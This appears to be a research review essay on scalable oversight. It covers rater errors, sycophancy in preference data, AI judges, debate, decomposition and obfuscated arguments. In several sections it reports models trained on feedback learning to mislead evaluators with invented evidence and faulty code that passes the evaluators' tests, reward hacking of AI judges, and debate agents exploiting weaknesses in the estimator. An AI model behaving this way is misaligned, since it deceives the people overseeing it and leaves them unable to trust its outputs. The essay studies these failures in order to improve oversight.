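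*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people can get reliable answers out of an unreliable chatbot. One group answered 100 multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU. Another answered 100 questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes for each question, too little to read the story. Both groups worked with the chatbot first and then, on different questions, alone. On the exam questions, people alone and the chatbot alone each scored 57.2%, while people using the chatbot scored 75.4%. On the stories, people alone scored 48.6%, the chatbot alone 59.2%, and people using the chatbot 76.8%.

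Each group had five members, and the results leave out the strongest, who beat the chatbot unaided. The other four answered all the same questions, so we can tell from their votes how far their mistakes overlapped:

| Task | One person | Vote of four | Vote of four if mistakes were independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exam questions, alone | 57% | 66% | 74% |
| Exam questions, with the chatbot | 75% | 78% | 92% |
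| Stories, alone | 49% | 50% | 62% |
| Stories, with the chatbot | 77% | 86% | 93% |

The last column is a calculation that assumes all questions are equally hard, wrong answers are spread evenly over the three wrong options, and ties are broken at random.

In every row, voting helped less than it would have if people's mistakes had been independent, even though the real votes gave more weight to confident answers. On the exam questions, the chatbot made people more accurate but cut the gain from voting from nine points to three. We would expect this if participants took the same wrong answers from the same source. On the stories, the gain rose from one point to nine with the chatbot, perhaps because different conversations turned up different passages. With only 100 questions, each score could be off by several points, so the smaller differences mean little.

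### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) went back to the transcripts to see how participants had outperformed the chatbot. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. They were most accurate when they sent none, and did worse on questions where they had cleared the chat and started again. The same patterns appeared in a replication with a stronger model, though not on the stories. Bowman and colleagues had suggested, by contrast, that strategies such as cross-examining the chatbot helped.

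Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted the chatbot's answers. By a rough calculation, someone who knows 43 of 100 four-choice questions and guesses the rest will score about 57, as these participants did alone. If they instead accept the chatbot's answers to the other 57 questions, and 57% of those answers are right, they will score about 76. Participants who had the chatbot's help averaged 75.4.

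The close match doesn't prove that participants mostly deferred to the chatbot. Hard questions probably led to longer conversations, which would link long conversations with wrong answers whatever strategy people used. But if participants did mostly defer, they caught few of the chatbot's mistakes on subjects they didn't know, and their advantage over the chatbot would disappear once it knew everything they knew.

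### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues then used questions that participants probably couldn't answer themselves, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers.

In the first experiment, 192 people from Prolific answered four questions each after chatting with a language model. The model alone was right 75% of the time and the people it assisted only 69%, so they would have done better to accept its answers. Other participants, who first read the model's arguments for both answers, scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone. The paper's extended version, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), adds that reading both arguments improved accuracy on questions the model got wrong.

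For the main study, the researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants estimated how likely each answer was, read an answer from an early version of GPT-4 and revised their estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. They knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 36 of the 48. About half the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

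The research questions did not help. Participants who had them were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, while always agreeing with the model would have scored 75%. The study had a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of eight percentage points, but it could have missed a small one. In the first wave of 67 people, those with the research questions did significantly worse, at 72% against 74%. The second wave of 39 people showed no significant difference.

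Participants moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right. After doing their own research, they were even surer. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. One wrote about a wrong answer, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

Finding no contradiction is often only weak evidence that an answer is right. Suppose research would expose a wrong answer one time in five and would never cast doubt on a right one. Someone who starts 75% sure and finds nothing should become 79% sure. Across wrong answers, their average confidence should fall to about 63%, because one time in five they discover the mistake and drop to zero. Participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead, so they were probably giving too much weight to evidence that agreed with the model, or missing evidence that didn't.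 Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. The guidance was also mediocre, as experts thought that only 39% of GPT-4's research questions for the twelve questions it got wrong would have pointed a non-expert towards the right answer.

The participants also tended to struggle with the same questions. In a statistical model of the confidence they placed in the right answer, measured in log-odds, the standard deviation was 0.85 between questions and 0.29 between people, so the variance between questions was almost nine times as large. Part of this must come from everyone reading the same GPT-4 answer, as raters would if a company gave them all the same assistant.

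Recchia and colleagues limit their null results to the simple methods and two-choice questions they tested. They did not test debates with several rounds, and they think experts might show less confirmation bias. They say little can be concluded from their results about whether scalable oversight can work in general. They recommend comparing any new method with simply accepting the model's answer. They knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method had beaten that baseline with a leading model.

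Raters who check facts with an AI assistant face a similar risk. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about work at Google DeepMind, Bridgers (2024) described how an assistant can raise raters' overall accuracy while making them worse on the items the assistant gets wrong. She gave no figures. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) later found this effect when raters saw the assistant's verdict, evidence and reasoning. On items where the assistant was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters without help. Telling them how confident the assistant was did not prevent this.

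Raters don't share all their errors. Ghafouri and colleagues found that identical content in PRISM, a dataset of human ratings, received scores across the whole scale. They suspect that people often have no real preference about routine answers and boilerplate greetings. For most commercial data, outsiders can't tell how much of the error is shared. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review which found that the methods sections of most major papers on RLHF give no figures for agreement between annotators.

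### What raters reward

The best-known studies of preference ratings date from 2023. Companies have since replaced the models in those studies, but today's raters probably share many of the earlier raters' habits.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, one group of crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error in chatbot answers, and a separate group scored the same answers for overall quality. The researchers estimated that refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the source material lowered it much less. A company that collects only an overall score will therefore get a weak signal about whether answers are true.

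The crowdworkers who marked errors also missed factual mistakes. The researchers carefully checked 300 answers for each kind of error and found more factual mistakes than the crowdworkers had, and the gap was wider for assertive answers. Quality scores also correlated with assertiveness (0.68), although good answers may sound more assertive.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for flattery in a public Anthropic dataset. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and estimated how each feature affected the rater's choice. No feature made more than about six percentage points' difference to an answer's chance of being chosen. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the features with the largest effect, but raters also favoured truthful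 answers.

They also wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. Crowdworkers chose between an answer that agreed persuasively and one that corrected the user and explained why. Most preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. These workers had no internet access and were not the users who held the mistaken belief.

The latest measurement, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), separates agreement that the user deserved from agreement that the user didn't. The researchers had a language model judge whether each claim by a user was valid and how far each answer went along with it. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

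| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers imagining they are the user) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (real users) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Raters in HH-RLHF, the dataset Sharma and colleagues studied, favour agreement, but more strongly when the user is right about a fact than when the user is wrong about a moral or personal matter. Chatbot Arena shows the opposite pattern. Its voters usually judge answers to their own questions, so this result fits Shapira and colleagues' prediction that people reward agreement more when they wrote the prompt. The comparison is only suggestive, because the datasets also differ in their topics and in the models that produced the answers.

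These figures make a universal preference for flattery unlikely. The errors could still do harm, because a small average bias can grow in training. A reward model trained on comparisons where agreement wins mostly when users are right may also learn to reward agreement in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any models on the human preferences, so their study doesn't show whether this happens.

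### Whether training passes the errors on

Zewe describes the clearest example in *Study: AI models fail to reproduce human judgements about rule violations*. Aparna Balagopalan and colleagues asked some people whether the dog in a photo looked aggressive, and others whether the same photo broke a building's rule against aggressive dogs. The first group's answers implied more violations, and the labels differed by 20% on average. The difference was 8% for photos of clothes and a dress code. The researchers then used one of their four datasets to train one model on each kind of label. The model trained on factual descriptions wrongly predicted violations more often. Neither group had necessarily made a mistake, but the wording of their instructions had shifted their labels in one direction, and the shift reached the trained model.

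The evidence from chatbots is more mixed. Sharma and colleagues generated up to 32 answers to each prompt and kept the one that the reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 scored highest. This reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured in the model they tested. But some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed, but reinforcement learning did not remove the sycophancy.

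Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, set out to show that feedback training makes models more convincing without making them more correct. Their models answered questions about long stories or wrote short programs. For the stories, they used one reward model that had learned from Chatbot Arena votes and another that had learned from people's judgements on the same kind of task. For the programs, they rewarded any answer that passed the two simplest tests, because their evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. Experienced readers and programming students then judged answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program:

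| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, judgements on this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, made more errors judging the trained models' answers. The evaluators were no less diligent than before, using the full three minutes on the stories and spending slightly longer on the programs (558 seconds against 540). The trained models supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but still passed the evaluators' own tests.

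A later review of the code weakens this result considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the software cut the stories so short that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the story. Training under these conditions can teach a model only to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering, training with the Chatbot Arena reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

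Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the part with human evaluators. They still consider the general risk plausible. When they used the newer model but cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed near chance, although it did not fall as the reward rose. The programming experiment had a milder version of the problem, with about a third of the prompts cut short.

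The human judgements that Wen and colleagues collected still show that training can make people approve more wrong answers. In the story task, the cause was probably a reward with no connection to the facts. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to feedback training in which the reward model can check answers against the source, but a reasonable warning about raters who don't read the source. The reward model would then be trained on scores that also had no connection to the facts.

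*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports an experiment whose results are consistent with Wen and colleagues' original claim. Feedback training raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction score by 48%, to more than 80%. It also increased the use of empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and statements that mislead while being literally true. The evaluators presumably failed to penalise these faults, but the result doesn't show which ones they found attractive.

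Some sycophantic answers have causes other than training on ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short description of the user directly before a question and measured how often 14 models agreed when they should have objected. The rate rose by seven percentage points on average, without further training. Researchers who find sycophancy in a finished model must therefore rule out other causes before attributing it to the raters.

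### What happens when an AI judge replaces the rater

Companies increasingly use models to judge AI answers because models are cheaper than people. Many of these models were trained on human preferences, either as reward models or through their own feedback training, so they may have learned raters' errors too.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested this with pairs of answers that differed mainly in one respect. They rewrote an answer to make it longer, turn it into a list, or add jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people voted on each pair, with 100 pairs for each feature. They then compared these votes with the choices of four reward models and three commercial chatbots acting as judges. Across all five features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority 39.4% of the time.

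Some of the models' preferences were exaggerated versions of human ones. In the data the reward models learned from, an answer with a list beat one without 65.5% of the time. In the test, models chose the list 89.5% of the time. We would expect this from a model that has learned a moderate preference and always picks the answer with the higher score. People in the test often preferred lists too, so the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of these pairs.

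Jargon was different. Answers with jargon had won only 54.4% of the comparisons in the training data, but the reward models went against the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs in the test. Raters may have chosen answers with jargon because those answers were also more knowledgeable. The reward models may then have learned to reward the jargon itself, which the raters would not have done when the two answers were otherwise alike. The commercial chatbots had a similar problem with flattery, preferring the flattering answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about half.

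After further training on pairs with the altered answer marked as worse, the reward models' preferences conflicted with people's in 32.5% of cases, down from 39.4%.

Claude 2's reward model, trained on both human and AI judgements, had the same weakness as the crowdworkers on difficult misconceptions. Sharma and colleagues found that it usually rated a correction with an explanation above a sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it rated the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. When the correction had no explanation, it rated the sycophantic answer higher 95% of the time.

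An AI judge's instructions can also introduce errors. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for values such as empathy and supportiveness. The prompt didn't mention sycophancy, but the instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained some copies of a small Llama model with judges that followed the instructions, and others with judges told to favour the opposite of each value. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time and the second group 36.9%. The gap was 0.3 points after ten steps and was still growing when training stopped.

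They had deliberately picked 20 values that were likely to produce this effect, while 20 random values shifted agreement in both directions. So the experiment shows that the mechanism exists, but not how common it is. The mechanism did not depend on human raters making mistakes. So far, AI judges used in place of human raters have tended to copy or exaggerate some of the raters' biases and add others. Using AI judges does remove carelessness and fatigue, which may still be very useful on questions they can answer correctly.

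### Raters who ignore their instructions

These experiments provide much less direct evidence about non-compliance than about bias. None was designed to measure how often raters skip a fact check or ignore a guideline on a particular topic.

The closest thing to a measurement is an attention check in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. The researchers sometimes replaced an answer with one written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers rated these misplaced answers lower more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. But they also marked the misplaced answers as less factual, although they had been told to judge facts regardless of what the prompt asked. The researchers suspect that a bad first impression affected every other judgement. The crowdworkers failed to follow instructions, but they don't seem to have been taking a deliberate shortcut.

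The other studies mostly recruited people who had reasons to do the work properly. Wen and colleagues paid bonuses for correct judgements, and Recchia and colleagues chose freelancers who had already completed a smaller version of the task. Their participants made many mistakes while apparently following instructions, so better compliance alone would not solve the problem. These studies are weak evidence of how people behave when they label thousands of items for a company at a fixed rate. Hundreds of annotators were removed from one preference dataset for failing checks, which suggests that some behave quite differently, but the number removed doesn't show which questions they got wrong or how many others went unnoticed.

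A company could measure how much of its raters' error comes from not checking the source by giving the same questions to two randomly chosen groups of raters. One group would work as usual. The other would have to quote the sentence in the source that supports their choice, and would get enough paid time to find it. If the usual group picked the wrong answer on 40% of lease questions and the other group on 10%, about 30 points of the error would come from not checking, and the remaining 10 from not understanding the lease or being misled. With 1,000 judgements in each group, the standard error of the difference would be about two points, so the company could run the comparison separately for each topic.

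It would also need to record how long raters spend on each question and whether they open the source, because requiring them to quote it changes their behaviour and so can't show what they normally do. It should then train one reward model on each group's choices and test both on new questions with known answers. If the model trained on the usual group's choices picks long wrong answers on leases but does well elsewhere, it has learned on which questions the raters stop checking.

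## Are smaller questions answered with fewer systematic errors?

A person who can't say whether a 100-clause lease allows subletting may easily tell whether a single clause does. Amplification and debate rely on something similar being true of hard questions in general, which researchers disagree about. Splitting a question helps only if people judge the parts better than they judge the whole, and by enough to make up for the larger number of judgements. It also helps less if all the parts depend on something everyone gets wrong. Since 2019, researchers have tried splitting up film reviews, novels and physics puzzles, with mixed results.

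### Judging one step of an argument

Ought (2020), a non-profit research group, tested whether people could judge a claim about a film review without reading the review. One expert read the review, wrote a claim that was either very likely true or very likely false, and in both cases supported it with subclaims and short quotations. A second expert picked quotations that counted against the claim. Each judge saw only one step, such as a subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. Several people judged each step, and the claim passed only if every step passed.

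| What the judges worked from | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotations, one step per judge | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose the pass marks after seeing the data. With a different pass mark, accuracy with subclaims fell to 55%. The experiment also used only about 50 claims, so the small advantage of subclaims over quotations alone could easily be due to chance.

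The judges tended to believe what they read. Their average estimate for most steps was above 50%, even when the expert had written the claim to be false. The best rule for the subclaims therefore relied almost entirely on the most sceptical judge's estimate, and failed a step if it was below 23%. Averaging the estimates would have let more false claims through, as we would expect if the judges shared a bias towards belief.

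Ought also examined nine false claims that passed under a more conventional rule. In eight of them, the judges did not notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The second expert could object only by quoting the review, and a quotation can't show that evidence is missing.

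In another case, the judges had to decide whether a film was about high-school activists. The quotations referred to the characters as "kids" and "brats", which made the claim plausible. Details elsewhere in the review showed that they were older, but no short quotation contained enough of those details. Someone who read the whole review would have been more likely to answer correctly, so here the parts were probably harder to judge than the whole. Ought used short reviews as a stand-in for texts too long for anyone to read in full.

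### Summaries of summaries

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) applied decomposition to whole novels. A program cut each book into about 200 passages. A version of GPT-3 summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and repeated this until it had one summary of the whole book. People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts at each level. Without decomposition, each piece of feedback would have cost over 50 times as much, because someone would have had to read the entire book.

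Wu and colleagues tested the model on 40 popular books from 2020. Two people read each book, wrote a summary and rated the other summaries out of seven. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six, as did some human summaries, but on average the model did much worse than people. Its summaries of whole books also scored lower than its work at any single level, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors that accumulated from one level to the next.

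The feedback could not correct many of these errors, because raters compared each summary only with the text the model had worked from. Above the lowest level, that text consisted of other summaries. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand for a dance. The model had not seen the rest of the chapter and wrote that the request was for "her hand in marriage". A rater at the next level would read about a marriage proposal and prefer a summary that mentioned it, correctly following the instructions but rewarding a false statement about the book.

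Wu and colleagues think letting raters consult the original text might have helped. That might still not recover a theme that runs through a whole novel, such as growing resentment, if each sign of it is too minor to include in a chapter summary. But decomposition leaves a record, so anyone who doubts a fact can trace it back to a passage.

Non-compliance seems to have been a smaller problem. The raters were trained and paid by the hour, and a colleague often gave them detailed feedback. They were instructed to judge how good each summary was for its length, so that longer summaries would not be rated higher just for containing more. Length had no significant effect on their ratings, which suggests that clear instructions and supervision can at least keep raters from favoring longer summaries.

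### Debates in front of human judges

In OpenAI's debate trials of 2019 and 2020, one person argued for the right answer to a physics puzzle and another for a wrong one. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. They began with crowdworkers, who rushed through the task, then switched to very able, motivated judges who spent about an hour on it. The debates still did not work reliably.

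The team later screened judges with a short test, accepting only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong. This excluded careless judges and kept those who didn't know the subject, the people debate was supposed to help.

A dishonest debater could also mislead careful judges by splitting the problem badly. Each claim could be true even though together they pointed to the wrong answer, so a judge who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong. The team responded by letting debaters argue about whether the claims supported the conclusion. The judge then had to decide that question too, and it was not necessarily an easy one.

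Later experiments have had mixed results. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn’t Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) found no benefit when people with limited access to a text read arguments and counterarguments about it. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes an experiment in which researchers hired half of New York University's debate team to argue about stories the judges couldn't see. They compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for the right answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reviews early experiments of this kind and reports that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. But an adviser who is wrong half the time is a weak baseline, so this doesn't show that debate is better than trusting a good model.

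Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, tested language models on programming, logic and mathematics. Debate was better than consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. We would expect this if debate helps by breaking a hard question into smaller ones, since a judge who can't answer the smaller questions wouldn't benefit.

Recchia and colleagues also collected long solutions in which experts had marked the mistakes. For some of the programming questions, human experts assessed an argument about whether a piece of code was correct. They were good at telling sound arguments from flawed ones, but they identified the same flaw as the reference answer only 60% of the time. This fell to 26% when the argument reached the right verdict for a wrong reason. Some of these mismatches may come from experts describing the same flaw differently.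 Still, recognizing that an argument is wrong seems to be easier than locating the flaw, which someone must be able to do for debate to work.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Elizabeth Barnes ran into this problem when she argued both sides of a puzzle about water squirting from two pipes. She was sure that, without friction, the water would squirt equally far from both pipes, because otherwise a perpetual motion machine would be possible. But she could also argue from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, that it would squirt further from one pipe. She knew this second argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

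Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (December 2020) used the term "obfuscated argument" for a long argument that contains a few flawed steps and leads to a false conclusion. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are flawed.

Suppose a stolen phone is in one of a building's 1,024 lockers. The honest debater has tracked the phone to the building but doesn't know which locker it is in. Her opponent says there is no phone, because there is none in lockers 1 to 512 and none in lockers 513 to 1,024. One of these two claims is false, and she has to guess which to challenge. The opponent then divides the half she chose in two, and she guesses again. After ten rounds one locker is left, and the judge opens it. The chance that it contains the phone is 1 in 1,024.

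The opponent's argument consists of 1,024 claims, each that a different locker is empty. As far as either debater can tell, each claim is 99.9% likely to be true, but they cannot all be true. The judge almost always sees an empty locker, which is also what the judge would see if there were no phone in the building.

The judge would need to open 973 lockers to have a 95% chance of finding the phone, which is almost as much work as searching the building without a debate. Human error also makes the search less informative. If the judge mistakes something else for a phone in 1% of lockers, a full search produces about ten false alarms whether or not the phone is there.

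In this example, the honest debater could show the judge her tracking data. In the physics puzzles, however, the honest argument was also long. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments, and each had more than 20 steps with much of the argument still unwritten. The debaters sometimes disagreed only slightly about a step, such as whether it was 96% or almost 100% likely. To side with the honest debater, judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step, which is probably unrealistic.

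A dishonest debater can build an obfuscated argument without knowing where its flaws are. To defend a false answer, they pick a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true otherwise. They assert this claim and argue that it supports the answer, then defend both the claim and its link to the answer in the same way. Barnes and Christiano thought they could build such an argument for every physics question they were studying.

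They concluded that people may be able to trust only arguments that are short enough for a search to find any flaw or robust enough to survive a few flaws. Amplification has a similar problem, because a tree can contain questions the model doesn't know how to answer, and people can't always tell such a tree from a good one without checking all of it. More accurate raters would not solve this, since nobody in the locker debate misjudges anything.

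A 2025 proposal called prover-estimator debate is meant to avoid the problem by having one model split a claim into parts while another estimates how likely each part is to be true. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained agents to play this game. The agents exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into play that conveyed no useful information, rather than learning the intended strategy. The theory behind the proposal applies when both sides play as well as possible, which training did not achieve in these experiments.

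### Small questions that still need judgement

Many of the questions that developers most want help with have no check as direct as a judge opening a locker to see whether it is empty, even after they are split into smaller questions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which UK AISI researchers published in May 2026, considers a plan to have AI agents study whether the next generation of AI is safe. People or agents would use this research to estimate the probability that the new system is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden objective.

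One small question within that estimate might be how much an experiment on a different model reveals about the new system. The researchers call this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task because it has no clear criteria for success and people's judgement about it is systematically flawed. Splitting the larger question isolates this one but doesn't make the answer easier to check. If people misjudge the experiment's relevance, every conclusion that relies on that judgement may be wrong.

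Whole fields can share a mistaken judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. If somebody had split a question about light into smaller ones, many of the answers would have assumed the aether existed. Experiments and the theory of relativity eventually corrected this mistake. The UK AISI researchers worry that developers may not get such a correction in time, because they might deploy a system before discovering that it is dangerous.

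They also expect training for human approval to concentrate a model's mistakes where reviewers miss them. Suppose a model makes an obvious mistake in 8% of its reports and a subtle one in another 2%. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious mistakes and 10% of the subtle ones, or 74% of all mistakes. Training penalises the mistakes reviewers catch, so obvious mistakes fall to 0.5% of reports while subtle ones stay at 2%. The reports are now much better, but reviewers catch only 26% of the remaining mistakes.

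The outcome is worse if subtle mistakes make a report more convincing. If training doubles the share of reports with subtle mistakes to 4%, the share with a mistake that reviewers miss rises from 2.6% to 3.65%. A company that measured its reviewers' accuracy before training would not expect this increase.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports a similar pattern in mathematics, with a language model as the judge. When a model was trained directly on the judge's scores, those scores kept rising, but its accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Training through debate reduced the problem, probably because the opponent gained by pointing out mistakes that the judge would have missed.

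AI systems may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. In one of the UK AISI researchers' examples, an agent gives a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming. Anyone who noticed this could fix it in seconds. But if a person splits the review into questions based on the mistakes human researchers usually make, the questions may not cover file names.

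### Ten studies that share an assumption

Answers to small questions can each be reasonable and still produce a badly wrong conclusion when combined. The UK AISI researchers give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that a new system is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave.

Suppose ten papers rely on the same theory, which has a 30% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, none of the papers shows anything. Assuming the papers have no other faults, the chance that all ten fail is 30%, because they fail together, and another hundred papers based on the same theory would not reduce it. A reader who treated the ten doubts as independent would put that chance at 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million.

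Ten reviewers could each read a different paper and correctly report that it has a 70% chance of being sound. The error arises only when someone combines their reports as if the doubts were independent. Its effect also depends on how the conclusion uses the papers. If the conclusion requires all ten to be sound, the chance of that is about 3% when the doubts are independent, but 70% when all ten papers share the same doubt.

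A person who notices the shared theory can make it a separate question and count the doubt about it only once. But reviewers may miss some connections, especially if they also believe the theory. The researchers add that papers in a group can depend on one another even when no two of them appear connected. Asking an agent to pick the few most important papers makes them easier to combine, but the result then depends on the agent's choice. Debate usually breaks a claim into steps of a logical argument, so it offers little guidance on combining uncertain answers that share the same doubts.

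### How much easier the parts must be

A supporter of decomposition can reply that the parts don't have to be free of error. The UK AISI researchers agree that splitting a task is useful as long as people judge each part better than the whole, but they don't yet know how far this is true of the research tasks that concern them.

How much more accurate people must be on the parts than on the whole question depends on the method. In a debate where the honest side can find the flaw, the judge rules on one disputed step, so debate helps if people misjudge that step 20% of the time and the whole question 30% of the time. Amplification may require a much larger gap, because errors add up across the parts. People can be far more accurate on every part than on the whole and still get a worse final answer. With ten essential parts and independent errors, for example, they must get fewer than about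 3.5% of the parts wrong to get the whole question wrong less than 30% of the time.

None of the experiments described here directly compared similar judges' error rates on a whole question and on its parts. For example, Ought's judges never read the full reviews, and the OpenAI trials measured whether judges chose the right side of a debate.

### A test that experts can mark

To study this, the UK AISI researchers suggest using tasks that an expert can check easily and a non-expert can't. The expert's answer shows whether the non-expert, working with or without help, was right. Recchia and colleagues' collection already contains suitable material, including solutions to legal and surgical questions in which experts have marked each sentence as correct or flawed.

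Researchers could randomly divide non-experts into three groups and give each group the same total paid time per solution. People in the first group would read a whole solution and decide whether it is sound. In the second group, each person would judge a single sentence, and someone else would combine the verdicts. The third group would judge debates in which an expert argues for each side. The researchers would then compare how often each group reaches the right verdict on the whole solution.

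They should also record which flawed sentences most people accept, and report results separately for sentences that state a checkable fact, such as what a statute says, and sentences that require judgement, such as whether an earlier case is relevant. Splitting could work very well for the factual sentences and do nothing for the others, and an overall average would hide this difference.

The debates would also show whether the honest expert can find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano said they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the mistakes in their obfuscated arguments. In these debates, some of the dishonest experts should use the method for building such arguments, and the honest experts should not see the marked errors.

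The researchers should then train a separate model on each group's verdicts and repeat the test on new questions. This would show whether splitting still helps once a model has learned what the judges approve of. A method that reduces errors from 30% to 15% on existing solutions may do much worse on solutions from a model trained to pass its checks.

To test how people combine evidence, the UK AISI researchers also suggest using completed research projects whose results are too recent for the models to have learned. Researchers could choose some projects where several studies relied on an assumption that later turned out to be false, and others where the shared assumption held up. Non-experts would receive the earlier studies and estimate how likely the conclusion was to be true. If splitting the task makes them more confident in both the true and the false conclusions, they are probably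 counting the same evidence several times.
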